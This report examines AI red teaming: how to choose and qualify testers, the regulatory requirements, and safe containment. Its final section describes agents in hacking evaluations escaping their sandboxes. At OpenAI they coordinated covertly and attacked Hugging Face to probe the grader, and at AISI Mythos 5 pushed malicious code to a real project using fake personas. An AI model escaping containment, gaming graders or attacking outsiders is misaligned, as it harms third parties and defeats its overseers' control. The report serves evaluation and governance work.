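A fair comparison would give both groups the same version of the same system, along with the same instructions, time and access. When Balazadeh and colleagues repeated their 32 prompts two to four months later, many of the failures had disappeared, sometimes from the same model that had first produced them. If one group had tested in August and another in November, they would in effect have tested different products. The organisers should also decide how much time each group spends on each model, since participants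 at that workshop preferred ChatGPT and reported most of their findings on it.

The groups being compared also need similar experience with chatbots. If experienced prompt writers compete with nurses who have never used a language model, the result will partly measure familiarity with the tool. Half a day of training for everyone would reduce the difference but not remove it.

The judges shouldn't know which group produced a transcript, because they may take a doctor's finding more seriously than a student's. They should also count rewordings of one successful prompt as a single flaw.

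To separate the two abilities, the organisers could pool all the transcripts and ask both groups to grade the same sample. The pooled transcripts would show which group provoked more failures, and the grades would show which group recognised more of them and which raised more false alarms. A panel would still have to decide which answers were harmful. A panel of doctors will tend to agree with the doctors in the test, so the sample should include some answers whose faults anyone can verify, such as a wrong calculation.

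### When specialists disagree

Experts can disagree about whether an answer is safe, so one expert's verdict is not conclusive. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, clinicians rated answers that health workers in Nigeria had given to patients' questions, with and without help from a GPT model. The clinicians agreed less about safety than about other qualities of the answers. Their agreement on safety was between 0.44 and 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suggest that clinicians differ in how much risk they tolerate and how much cautionary wording they expect.

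Raters can disagree even about factual errors. In *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions*, raters agreed so little about which answers contained hallucinations (statements the model made up) that the researchers could describe the apparent link between hallucination and harm only as potential.

Disagreement on this scale affects how to read the medical results. In the study by Draelos and colleagues, only one physician judged each answer, so some of the 43.2% for Llama may reflect strict doctors. The ranking of the chatbots is more reliable, because the same physician judged all four answers to a question and any strictness would have applied to all of them. Chang and colleagues had two medical students review every answer and a third settle any disagreement. This guards against individual mistakes, although three students with similar training could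 still miss the same problems.

"Physician" also covers a wide range of experience. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), 160 physicians from 14 specialities spent two months reviewing test questions for a medical model, and 47% were in their first or second year of residency. Questions the model failed five times went to a panel, where at least two licensed clinicians assessed each one. The researchers then removed or rewrote the questions the experts couldn't agree on.

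That is reasonable when you are building a test that needs an answer key. A red team that did the same with its findings would lose useful information, since patients will receive the disputed answers too. The team would do better to report that two out of three doctors considered an answer dangerous and explain why the third didn't.

Disagreement among specialists does not mean that laypeople would judge as well. Two doctors may disagree about whether a chatbot should have told someone with back pain to see a doctor this week or next, but both will object to advice to give a newborn water.

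### What automated testers add

Automated attackers can try far more inputs than any group of people. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one language model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot. The chatbot replied offensively to 3.7% of them, or more than 18,000.

Large numbers don't guarantee variety, though. When the researchers trained the attacking model to provoke as many offensive replies as possible, its success rate rose above 40%, but it kept exploiting one weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. The questions in a human-written set were offensive far more often than the automated ones, and the researchers concluded that people and machines were finding different kinds of failure. These models are now very old, but it is still worth checking any automated test for the tendency to repeat whatever works.

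A more recent and more direct comparison comes from conventional security. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ten security professionals and several AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The agents searched more systematically and could attack many points at once. Some versions of the researchers' own agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the agents also raised more false alarms and struggled with graphical interfaces.

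So the agents' advantage was in searching widely, and part of their weakness was in recognising what they had found. False alarms are fairly easy to deal with in this setting because a professional can test the supposed vulnerability, whereas checking a false alarm about medical advice takes a clinician's time. Since the target was a computer network, the study also does not show how the same agents would do against a language model.

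Specialist knowledge seems to matter even when software carries out the attack. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) concludes that fully autonomous teams performed only as well as their domain knowledge allowed. In one challenge, a human team gave its AI system nothing beyond the original task description, and the team did no better than the autonomous ones. The evidence is thin because it comes from a few challenges, and technical restrictions also held back some of the agents.

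A practitioner whom Ren and colleagues interviewed made a similar point about tools that red team language models. The interviewee thought that human experts had to supply the first examples and principles in a field where no data exist yet. The same limit applies to automated grading. Draelos and colleagues note that HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, marks a model down for unsafe content only if clinicians listed that content in advance for the question, and clinicians can't list every way to give bad medical advice.

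### When the model knows more than the tester

Specialists no longer always know more than the model, although the argument so far assumes that they do. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) covers practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. That model is now well out of date, so the gap has probably grown.

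A specialist is still useful when a model gets a higher test score. A model that scores 44% gets more than half the questions wrong, and a virologist may know the answer to some of those. Draelos and colleagues also point out that a medical exam question supplies all the necessary information and has one right answer, whereas a patient's question is often short and leaves out something important. A model could outscore most doctors on the exam and still fail to ask a patient how many weeks pregnant she is.

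But as models improve, an expert's objections get harder to interpret. In the invented example below, an expert judges 1,000 answers. She spots 90% of the wrong answers and accepts 90% of the right ones, no matter how good the model is.

| Share of the model's answers that are right | Wrong answers she flags | Right answers she flags | Share of her objections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 360 | 60 | 86% |
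| 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 99% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The expert is as good in the last row as in the first, but 11 out of 12 of her objections are mistaken. A developer might start to ignore her and would then miss the nine real errors. The table may also overstate her performance, because it assumes that she does equally well on every kind of error. If she and the model learned from the same outdated textbook, she will tend to accept the answers it gets wrong.

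People can still judge such a model by checking some claims that they couldn't have produced themselves. A programmer can run the code, and a librarian can look up a reference. This can be slow. Chang and colleagues found citations in which the authors, title, journal and year were all correct, but somebody had to open the article to find that it didn't support the claim.

A team can also divide a long answer among several narrower specialists. A virologist who works on influenza may know little about growing a different virus, and an average score does not show such differences. A second AI model can also look for mistakes, although it may make the same errors as the first.

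It also helps to test the judges. The organisers can mix in answers with known errors and count how many each expert catches. If an expert finds 18 out of 20 planted errors in drug doses but only 6 out of 20 in laboratory procedures, the team has good reason to trust her on doses and to look for someone else for the procedures. The planted errors should resemble the model's real mistakes, which are often subtle, because an expert who catches an absurd dose may still miss a plausible but wrong one.

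Some of a model's answers, such as advice on growing a dangerous virus, can be checked only by experiment, and the experiment might be too dangerous to run. In that case, the team should report that nobody could judge the answer instead of counting it as safe.

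## What qualifications do laws, standards and certificates ask for?

Planting known errors and counting how many an expert catches tests their judgement directly, but it takes time to prepare. Laws, standards and certificates mostly rely on evidence that an outsider can check more easily, such as a degree, years of work, a reference or an exam pass. A voluntary EU code has the most detailed requirements for people who test AI models. An agreement between the White House and six AI companies calls for outside assessment but doesn't set qualifications. The EU has much stricter rules for people who test banks' computer systems.

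### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce their systemic risks. It lists no qualifications for the testers.

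These qualifications are in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The independent experts who led the drafting describe the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU AI Act. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet Article 55 of the Act. Developers that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must still meet Article 55 and show the Commission how they do so.

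The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. It can't fine a developer merely for using testers who lack the qualifications in the Code, but it could conclude that poor testing by unqualified people broke Article 55.

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. It gives three indicative qualifications:

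- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or research or engineering experience of the same standard, in a subject relevant to the risk
- having designed or developed an evaluation method for the risk that is published, and is either peer-reviewed or in wide use
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, comparable experience from studying it or from a field whose knowledge carries over directly

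The listed qualifications are alternatives, and "indicative" means that a developer can argue that other evidence is enough. The team as a whole must combine two kinds of knowledge. Five virologists with PhDs would each have a listed qualification, but the team would not meet this requirement if none of them knew how to test a model. The appendix doesn't state how many members need a qualification.

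The exception for new fields matters a lot in AI red teaming because many practitioners can't claim three years of experience. More than half of the people Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed had been doing the work for less than a year. A former penetration tester among them could count earlier security work. People can disagree about what other experience carries over "directly", and a developer that wants to use a particular team will probably interpret the exception generously.

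Statistics and languages don't appear in the list. The Code partly makes up for this by also setting a standard for the tests. Results must be as accurate as possible within the test, a reasonable guide to behaviour outside it, and reproducible. The glossary suggests how a team might show this, for example with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and figures for how far human graders agreed. A team of PhDs would have the right qualifications but would still fail this standard if it tried each prompt only once. The standard for tests is arguably more useful to readers of the team's report than the one for testers, because it concerns what the team did.

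The Code also requires the team to elicit at least as much from the model as the relevant criminals or other misusers could. A team that met this requirement last year might therefore fail it now if attackers have improved, even though its members hold the same degrees.

Much AI red teaming falls outside these rules. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks. The Code covers models and not the products built on them, so a hospital that buys a booking assistant gets little help from it in choosing testers. The qualifications also do not apply to the quicker, often automated checks that developers run while building a model.

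### Time and access

Good testers need enough time and access, and the Code covers both. Where appropriate, developers have to let the team see a model's internal workings and use the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also supply computing power and engineers who can fix a faulty test, because a software bug could make a dangerous model look incapable.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. This has to cover designing or adapting the test, fixing it, running it and analysing the results. It is much longer than the two hours or so that participants had at the medical workshop run by Balazadeh and colleagues, but could be short for a team that has to invent a method or wait for laboratory results. The figure is not a legal minimum, so a developer can depart from it with a good reason.

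### Outside evaluators, and what happens if there are none

Appendix 3.5 also requires developers to have independent external evaluators. These evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, and proper information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The appendix doesn't require a particular degree or number of years of experience.

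"Independent" means the evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. The developer can't store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's replies without the evaluators' permission. This makes it harder for the developer to learn the test and prepare the model for it.

Under one of two exceptions, a developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. Roughly, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, create no materially different risk, and have no known differences that would make it more dangerous.

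The second exception applies when a developer can't find anyone qualified. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It can then rely on its own tests, but must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

This is better than requiring an outside evaluation in every case. A clean report from a weak team is poor evidence of safety, so a developer that can find only such a team loses little by hiring nobody, and the gap in the evidence is then obvious. The drawback is that the developer runs the search, judges who is qualified and decides how much the uncertainty matters. A developer that offered low fees at a busy time of year might find nobody and proceed anyway.

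A shortage of qualified testers is quite possible. The experts who led the drafting assumed that these obligations would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They also cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced models. If it doesn't, many more developers will be looking for the few virologists who can also test a language model.

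### How the AI Office wants to score evaluators

The words "adequately qualified" leave a lot to judgement, so the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is developing a system for scoring evaluators. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, where experts from 19 of the 20 organisations it had selected took part. On 21 October it published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

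Under the proposed system, a qualified evaluator should know the field of the risk and have the skills to assess it, and an independent evaluator should be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants broadly welcomed the proposal but raised concerns and asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence. The Office describes its views as provisional.

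Financial independence is hard to score because someone has to pay for the work. An evaluator can risk annoying a developer that provides 5% of its income, but probably not one that provides 80%, even if the contract promises complete freedom.

Anyone designing a scoring system also has to decide whether strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. An evaluator who scores 9 out of 10 for expertise and 3 for independence has the same total as one who scores 6 for both. The first might find a serious flaw and play it down, while the second might never find it. A client would want to see both scores, and a regulator might want a minimum for each.

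The June invitation to the workshop, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), gave two alternative grounds for selection: experience of high-quality evaluations, including red teaming, or a record of influential work on AI governance, such as prominent white papers. An organisation could in principle help to shape the criteria without having tested a model. Some participants may also apply to evaluate models later and would benefit from criteria that suit them, which is hard to avoid in such a small field.

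The proposed criteria concern evaluators that developers hire. According to the invitation, the workshop did not cover experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate models.

Another workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November asks what extra qualifications these evaluators need, whether public tiers of qualification would help, and who could grade them. It also asks how to count confidential work. This affects many red teamers, because someone who has tested unreleased models for five years under a confidentiality agreement may have less work they can show than an academic with one well-known paper.

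If the AI Office does the grading, it will need people who can recognise good work. The experts who led the drafting wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They warned that if the Office recruited in the ordinary way, it would lose much of the best talent to bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

### The White House accord

The US government has taken a looser approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document sets out four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work,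 and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has since committed to hiring an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House published the dates on the evening of 3 December, which left about 19 working days to hire. Under the EU Code, the public call for evaluators alone might take 20 working days. The companies had known since September that they would need an auditor, so some may have started looking well before the dates were published.

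The accord's best-known gap is that it doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessment. Desai (2026) makes this criticism in *Schellman CEO* and adds that the accord doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's point about the gap is sound, though she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and would gain from a rule requiring assessors to be accredited.

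The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two different jobs. An auditor, who needs experience with controls and evidence, might check that a company investigated every alert from its monitoring system. An evaluator, who needs red-teaming skills, might try to make the model do something dangerous without setting off an alert. Desai accepts that neither background qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system. A company that hired only an auditor could have excellent records and still not know that its monitor is easy to evade.

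Desai wants minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work. She also warns against making the process too expensive for smaller developers to take part. That warning applies to her own proposals, since accreditation costs money and favours firms that already have it.

Eleven days before the accord, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more specific demands. The signatories want every leading AI company to embed several evaluation organisations, each with deep technical expertise in the risk it covers. They also want evaluators to be able to publish their disagreements, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on what they find.

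Independence can be difficult to secure even with written rules. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the employment check in the Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access if its report is unfavourable.

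Tighter rules on employment would reduce the supply of expertise, because many of those who know most about testing the latest models learned it at the companies that make them. If evaluators had to wait two years after leaving a developer before doing evaluations, they would be more independent, but their knowledge would be two years older. The AI Office has listed such cooling-off periods as a possible topic for January. One compromise would be to let recent employees advise on methods while others judge the results.

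### Plans for an assurance profession

Britain has treated qualifications partly as a matter of building an industry. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 UK companies offering AI assurance, which means measuring and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. It valued the market at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and projected that it would grow about 30% a year, to over £18.8 billion by 2035, if barriers to AI adoption come down. Independent firms made up only a small part of the market.

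In the roadmap, the government favoured professional certification as a first step towards better quality, with a code of ethics and a skills framework to come before it. The roadmap was a plan for setting qualifications and did not impose any. That government has since left office, so its successor may choose another course.

At that rate of growth, a country could train many assessors quickly and still have few good ones, because new assessors need experienced supervisors and AI red teaming has few. A certificate introduced too early might also make the wrong skills standard.

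A policy can fail even if its assessors are competent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) reviews proposals that range from independent audits of particular uses to a single body that would test models. It warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks or protect companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A highly qualified auditor couldn't have fixed that, because the law determined what the audit had to examine.

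Lawmakers are often still learning what evaluators do. News From The States (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, describes this problem in California, which, like dozens of countries, wants mandatory AI audits. Lawmakers can study bank security as an older model.

### Stricter rules for people who test banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires certain banks and other financial firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test, usually every three years. A red team imitates a realistic attacker on the firm's live systems. A mistake could interrupt payments or expose customers' data, which helps explain why the rules for testers are so detailed.

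Article 27 requires testers to be of the highest suitability and reputation, with specific expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming. They must be certified by an accreditation body in an EU country or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. They must also provide independent assurance, or an audit report, that they manage the risks of the test properly, and carry professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

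The technical standards that the Commission adopted in 2025 set numerical minimums for some of these requirements. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two other testers with two years each. Its members must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments between them, and the provider must supply at least five references. The team must also know about the business of the firm it is testing. In exceptional cases, a bank can hire a provider that doesn't meet these requirements, as long as the bank takes and records steps to reduce the resulting risks.

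| | EU Code for AI models | White House accord | EU rules for testing banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary way of complying with binding duties | Voluntary | Binding |
| Experience | Three years' relevant work is one of several indicative qualifications | None specified | Five years for the manager, two for each of two other testers |
| References | None specified | None specified | At least five |
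| Insurance | None specified | None specified | Compulsory |
| Knowledge of the field | Compulsory | None specified | Compulsory |
| If no qualified tester is available | The developer goes ahead and allows for the uncertainty | No rule | In exceptional cases, the bank can hire a less qualified one and reduce the risks |

The bank rules are easier to enforce, because anyone can count years and references. But they would work badly if a regulator copied them unchanged for AI. To have five years' experience attacking chatbots by the end of 2026, a manager would need to have started in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Very few people did, so most managers would qualify through conventional security work. They might be excellent at testing an agent's access to a database but not know how to judge its medical advice.

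A three-person team testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon might include a virologist with a PhD, someone with 18 months of AI red teaming experience, and a penetration tester with six years of experience. This team looks sensible under the EU Code, but it would fail the experience rules for banks because only the penetration tester has enough years. If two more penetration testers replaced the other members, the team could meet those rules, but nobody on it would know whether the model's laboratory instructions would work.

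References can also mislead, because weak teams tend to give more clean reports than strong ones and so might have little trouble finding five happy clients. A client could instead ask for a reference from someone who received bad news, and find out whether the finding was correct.

Insurance mainly ensures that someone can pay if a test causes damage. It isn't evidence of skill either, though an insurer has a reason to ask how a team works. AI red teams that work on live systems need insurance as much as bank testers do, and it is perhaps the easiest of the bank requirements to adopt.

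### What practical exams test

Individual testers can also take an exam to earn a certificate. OffSec's OSAI and Hack The Box's COAE come from companies that train penetration testers. Learn Prompting's AIRTP+ comes from a company that teaches prompt writing and organised HackAPrompt, a competition in tricking language models. All three certificates include practical work in which candidates attack AI systems.

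In a practical exam, the candidate has to work out what kind of system it is, try an attack, understand why it failed and try something else, so someone who has only memorised terms is unlikely to pass. An exam that also requires a written report can show whether the candidate keeps proper records. OffSec's older penetration testing exam, the OSCP, gives candidates almost 24 hours to break into a set of machines and another 24 to write up what they did.

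Examiners need answers they can mark. The simplest way to get them is to plant a weakness in a system and hide a piece of text that candidates can reach only by exploiting it. This is a fair test of whether candidates can provoke a failure, but a much poorer test of whether they can recognise one, because they know they have succeeded when they find the text. On a real job, the system may produce a plausible page about drug doses, and the tester may have nothing to indicate whether it is wrong.

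Candidates in such an exam also know there is something to find. A client's product might have no serious flaw of the kind the team is looking for, so the tester has to decide when to stop and how much a lack of findings means. One success may be enough to pass an exam, but a client needs to know whether the attack works once in three attempts or once in 3,000. The examiner has usually also chosen the target, so the candidate doesn't have to work out who might attack the product and whom that would hurt.

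No general exam could cover medicine, finance and every language community. An exam taken alone also does not show whether a tester would listen to a nurse on the team. Many certificates need renewal, and some commit their holders to a code of ethics, but neither requirement solves these problems.

A client can roughly judge how relevant a certificate is to a particular job from the examiner's background. An exam based on penetration testing is probably more relevant for testing an agent that can read files and send emails, while skill with prompts may matter more for a chatbot that can only reply to messages. The client should check the current syllabus, since very little about what candidates had to do is clear from an exam's name.

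Accreditation applies to organisations, and one that mentions AI may not cover the testing of AI systems. CREST, an international body that accredits security testing companies, introduced an AI module in July 2026 that assesses how companies use AI in their penetration tests. A company could do well by supervising its AI tools closely and checking their findings by hand, without ever having tested a language model for jailbreaks. Before relying on an accreditation, a client should ask whether it assesses the use of AI tools or the testing of AI systems.

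A certificate may also cover the product rather than the people who tested it. Desai welcomes a joint scheme from the accountancy body AICPA and the company AIUC, which pairs an established examination of a company's controls with a certificate called AIUC-1. The scheme includes technical tests of AI agents, with retesting every quarter. A buyer can learn something about the agent from the certificate, but would still have to find out who tested it and what they knew.

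### Does a certificate predict good work?

There seems to be no published evidence that holders of any of these certificates find more flaws in AI systems than other testers do. The closest evidence comes from conventional penetration testing, where clients told Knowles and colleagues that they couldn't always tell providers apart, even some that held recognised approvals. That doesn't prove the approvals were useless, because the clients may have been poor judges. A low pass rate wouldn't prove that a certificate identifies better testers, because an exam can be hard in ways that have nothing to do with the job.

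Passing even a good exam is weaker evidence of skill if candidates can retake it. Suppose a client picks at random from 100 strong and 100 weak testers, which gives a 50% chance of picking a strong one. Strong testers pass the exam 80% of the time and weak ones 30% of the time. After one attempt, 80 strong and 30 weak testers have passed, so a certificate holder has about a 73% chance of being strong. If everyone can try up to three times, about 99 strong and 66 weak testers pass, and that chance falls to 60%.

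This calculation assumes that a weak tester has the same chance of passing on every attempt. But some people fail, study and improve, and their second attempt is a fairer measure than their first. Asking candidates how many attempts they needed is still worthwhile.

The calculation also treats skill as a single ability. If strong and weak judges of medical answers are equally likely to pass a prompt injection exam, a hospital can't use the certificate to identify who can judge medical answers. It could use the certificate to shortlist people for the security work, then give them a copy of its assistant with five technical and five clinical flaws planted in it. A tester who found all the technical flaws and none of the clinical ones would be a good hire alongside a nurse who can judge the medical answers.

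## What skill does it take to run a test safely?

A tester who found every flaw the hospital planted in a copy of its assistant could still do damage when testing the real one. To see whether an attacker could make the assistant cancel appointments, the tester has to try it, and if the attempt works on the live calendar, a patient loses an appointment. Preventing this takes containment, meaning technical limits that keep a tested system from affecting anything outside the test. It also takes someone to watch the test and someone with the authority to stop it.

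Containment is harder when the system is an agent, because the agent chooses its own steps. Evaluators also tend to test agents in their most dangerous form, with safeguards switched off to elicit the model's full ability. In early experiments, OpenAI found that agents in a hacking test could become over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task when run with the software and instructions of its commercial product. A product's good safety record is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a red team's test.

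In July 2026, agents in hacking tests at OpenAI and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a given weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access and no intended way to contact other agents. But the agents could install software through a shared internal service that was connected to the internet.

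OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents turned this service into a message board and then into a route to the internet. METR, an independent evaluator, sent investigators to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

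Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents worked out within hours how to produce the hidden texts by cheating, but they believed OpenAI's grader would check how they had got them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. The grader didn't make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

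The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Later they gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had several chances to stop this:

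- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run. They saw that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and move around the network, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They closed the weaknesses they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

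The leaders who handled the July problem didn't know what the message board meant for containment. OpenAI began stopping the tests after an alert on 19 July, eight days after agents first broke into Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in.

OpenAI has since removed the shared service from these tests, put two separate layers of network limits around risky work, and extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It also now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

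It makes sense to pause a test when in doubt because a break-in can cost far more than an unnecessary pause. Suppose an unnecessary pause costs $20,000 and a break-in costs $5 million. If pausing would prevent the break-in, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of one is above 0.4%. On-call staff who wait until they are fairly sure something is wrong will therefore pause far too late.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitors after learning exactly what these agents had done, and the next failure may look different. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards.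 OpenAI is developing tools that would let responders halt tests quickly anywhere in the company. But these tools would have made little difference on 27 June, because the staff knew about the run and let it continue.

### The attack on an open-source project

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that compared two simulated networks, in which agents had to find a protected piece of data. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

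In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used several invented people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being careful.

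AISI lists several failures of its own. It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary before. Nobody was watching the test live, and the behaviour, which began on 25 July, went unnoticed until a general security alert revealed it on 28 July. Staff then ended every run within an hour.

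AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access and is adding finer network limits, live monitoring, and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) adds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

One way to meet that standard is to simulate everything. AISI did this for *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), using language models to stand in for the outside world. GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models, but none of its actions could reach a real person.

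One drawback of simulation is that a model may behave differently if it believes that nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model writes that it thinks the situation is fake. Simulation is therefore the better place for most red teams to start.

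### Was it lack of skill, poor procedure or surprise?

OpenAI and AISI were among the most experienced organisations in the field, so a client can't assume a well-known team will test safely. What a client should ask for depends on why the tests went wrong. A team that lacks skill needs training or new members, and a team with poor procedures needs better rules. If nobody could have foreseen the models' behaviour, a team needs containment that doesn't rely on predicting it.

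Lack of technical skill is the weakest explanation for what went wrong. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to build them. OpenAI's responders correctly traced the June alert to the test, but they seem to have lacked a different kind of knowledge. A security engineer can see that a program is sending odd traffic without recognising that separate agents have started working together or knowing why that matters. OpenAI now says that recognising such behaviour can take specialists in alignment (getting models to act as intended) as well as in security. A team of able people can still lack some of the skills a job needs.

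The models' behaviour surprised people. The agents at OpenAI used previously unknown software flaws, and AISI had not expected anything so severe. But surprise became a weaker excuse over time. By 5 July, OpenAI had seen its agents break out of their limits more than once. AISI's runs began to go wrong on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed its incident. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reasonably asks why AISI was still running such a test without better live monitoring and internet controls.

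Poor procedure best explains what both organisations describe. At OpenAI, what one team knew in May didn't reach the people making decisions in July, and AISI kept applying a judgement about older models to newer ones. These ordinary lapses led to attacks on outsiders because the models had unexpected abilities.

This conclusion relies heavily on what the two organisations have said about themselves. METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI, and the investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were (Greenblatt, 2026). METR also says that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some decisions about the report's wording. It stands by its findings, but they concern what the agents did, and no outsider has published a comparable study of what the staff did.

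A third set of cases looks more like a basic technical mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in tests built by one outside partner. The partner told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude got into real companies' systems. One incident happened in January but was found only in August, because Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the set that contained it. Someone could have checked for an open connection in a few minutes by trying to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox before the tests started.

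### Handling what a test leaves behind

A successful test can produce dangerous material, such as working attack code, stolen passwords or instructions for making a weapon. Before it starts, the team has to decide who may see this material, where to store it and when to delete it. The report should give the people fixing the problem enough detail to reproduce it, while a version for wider circulation can describe the weakness in general terms.

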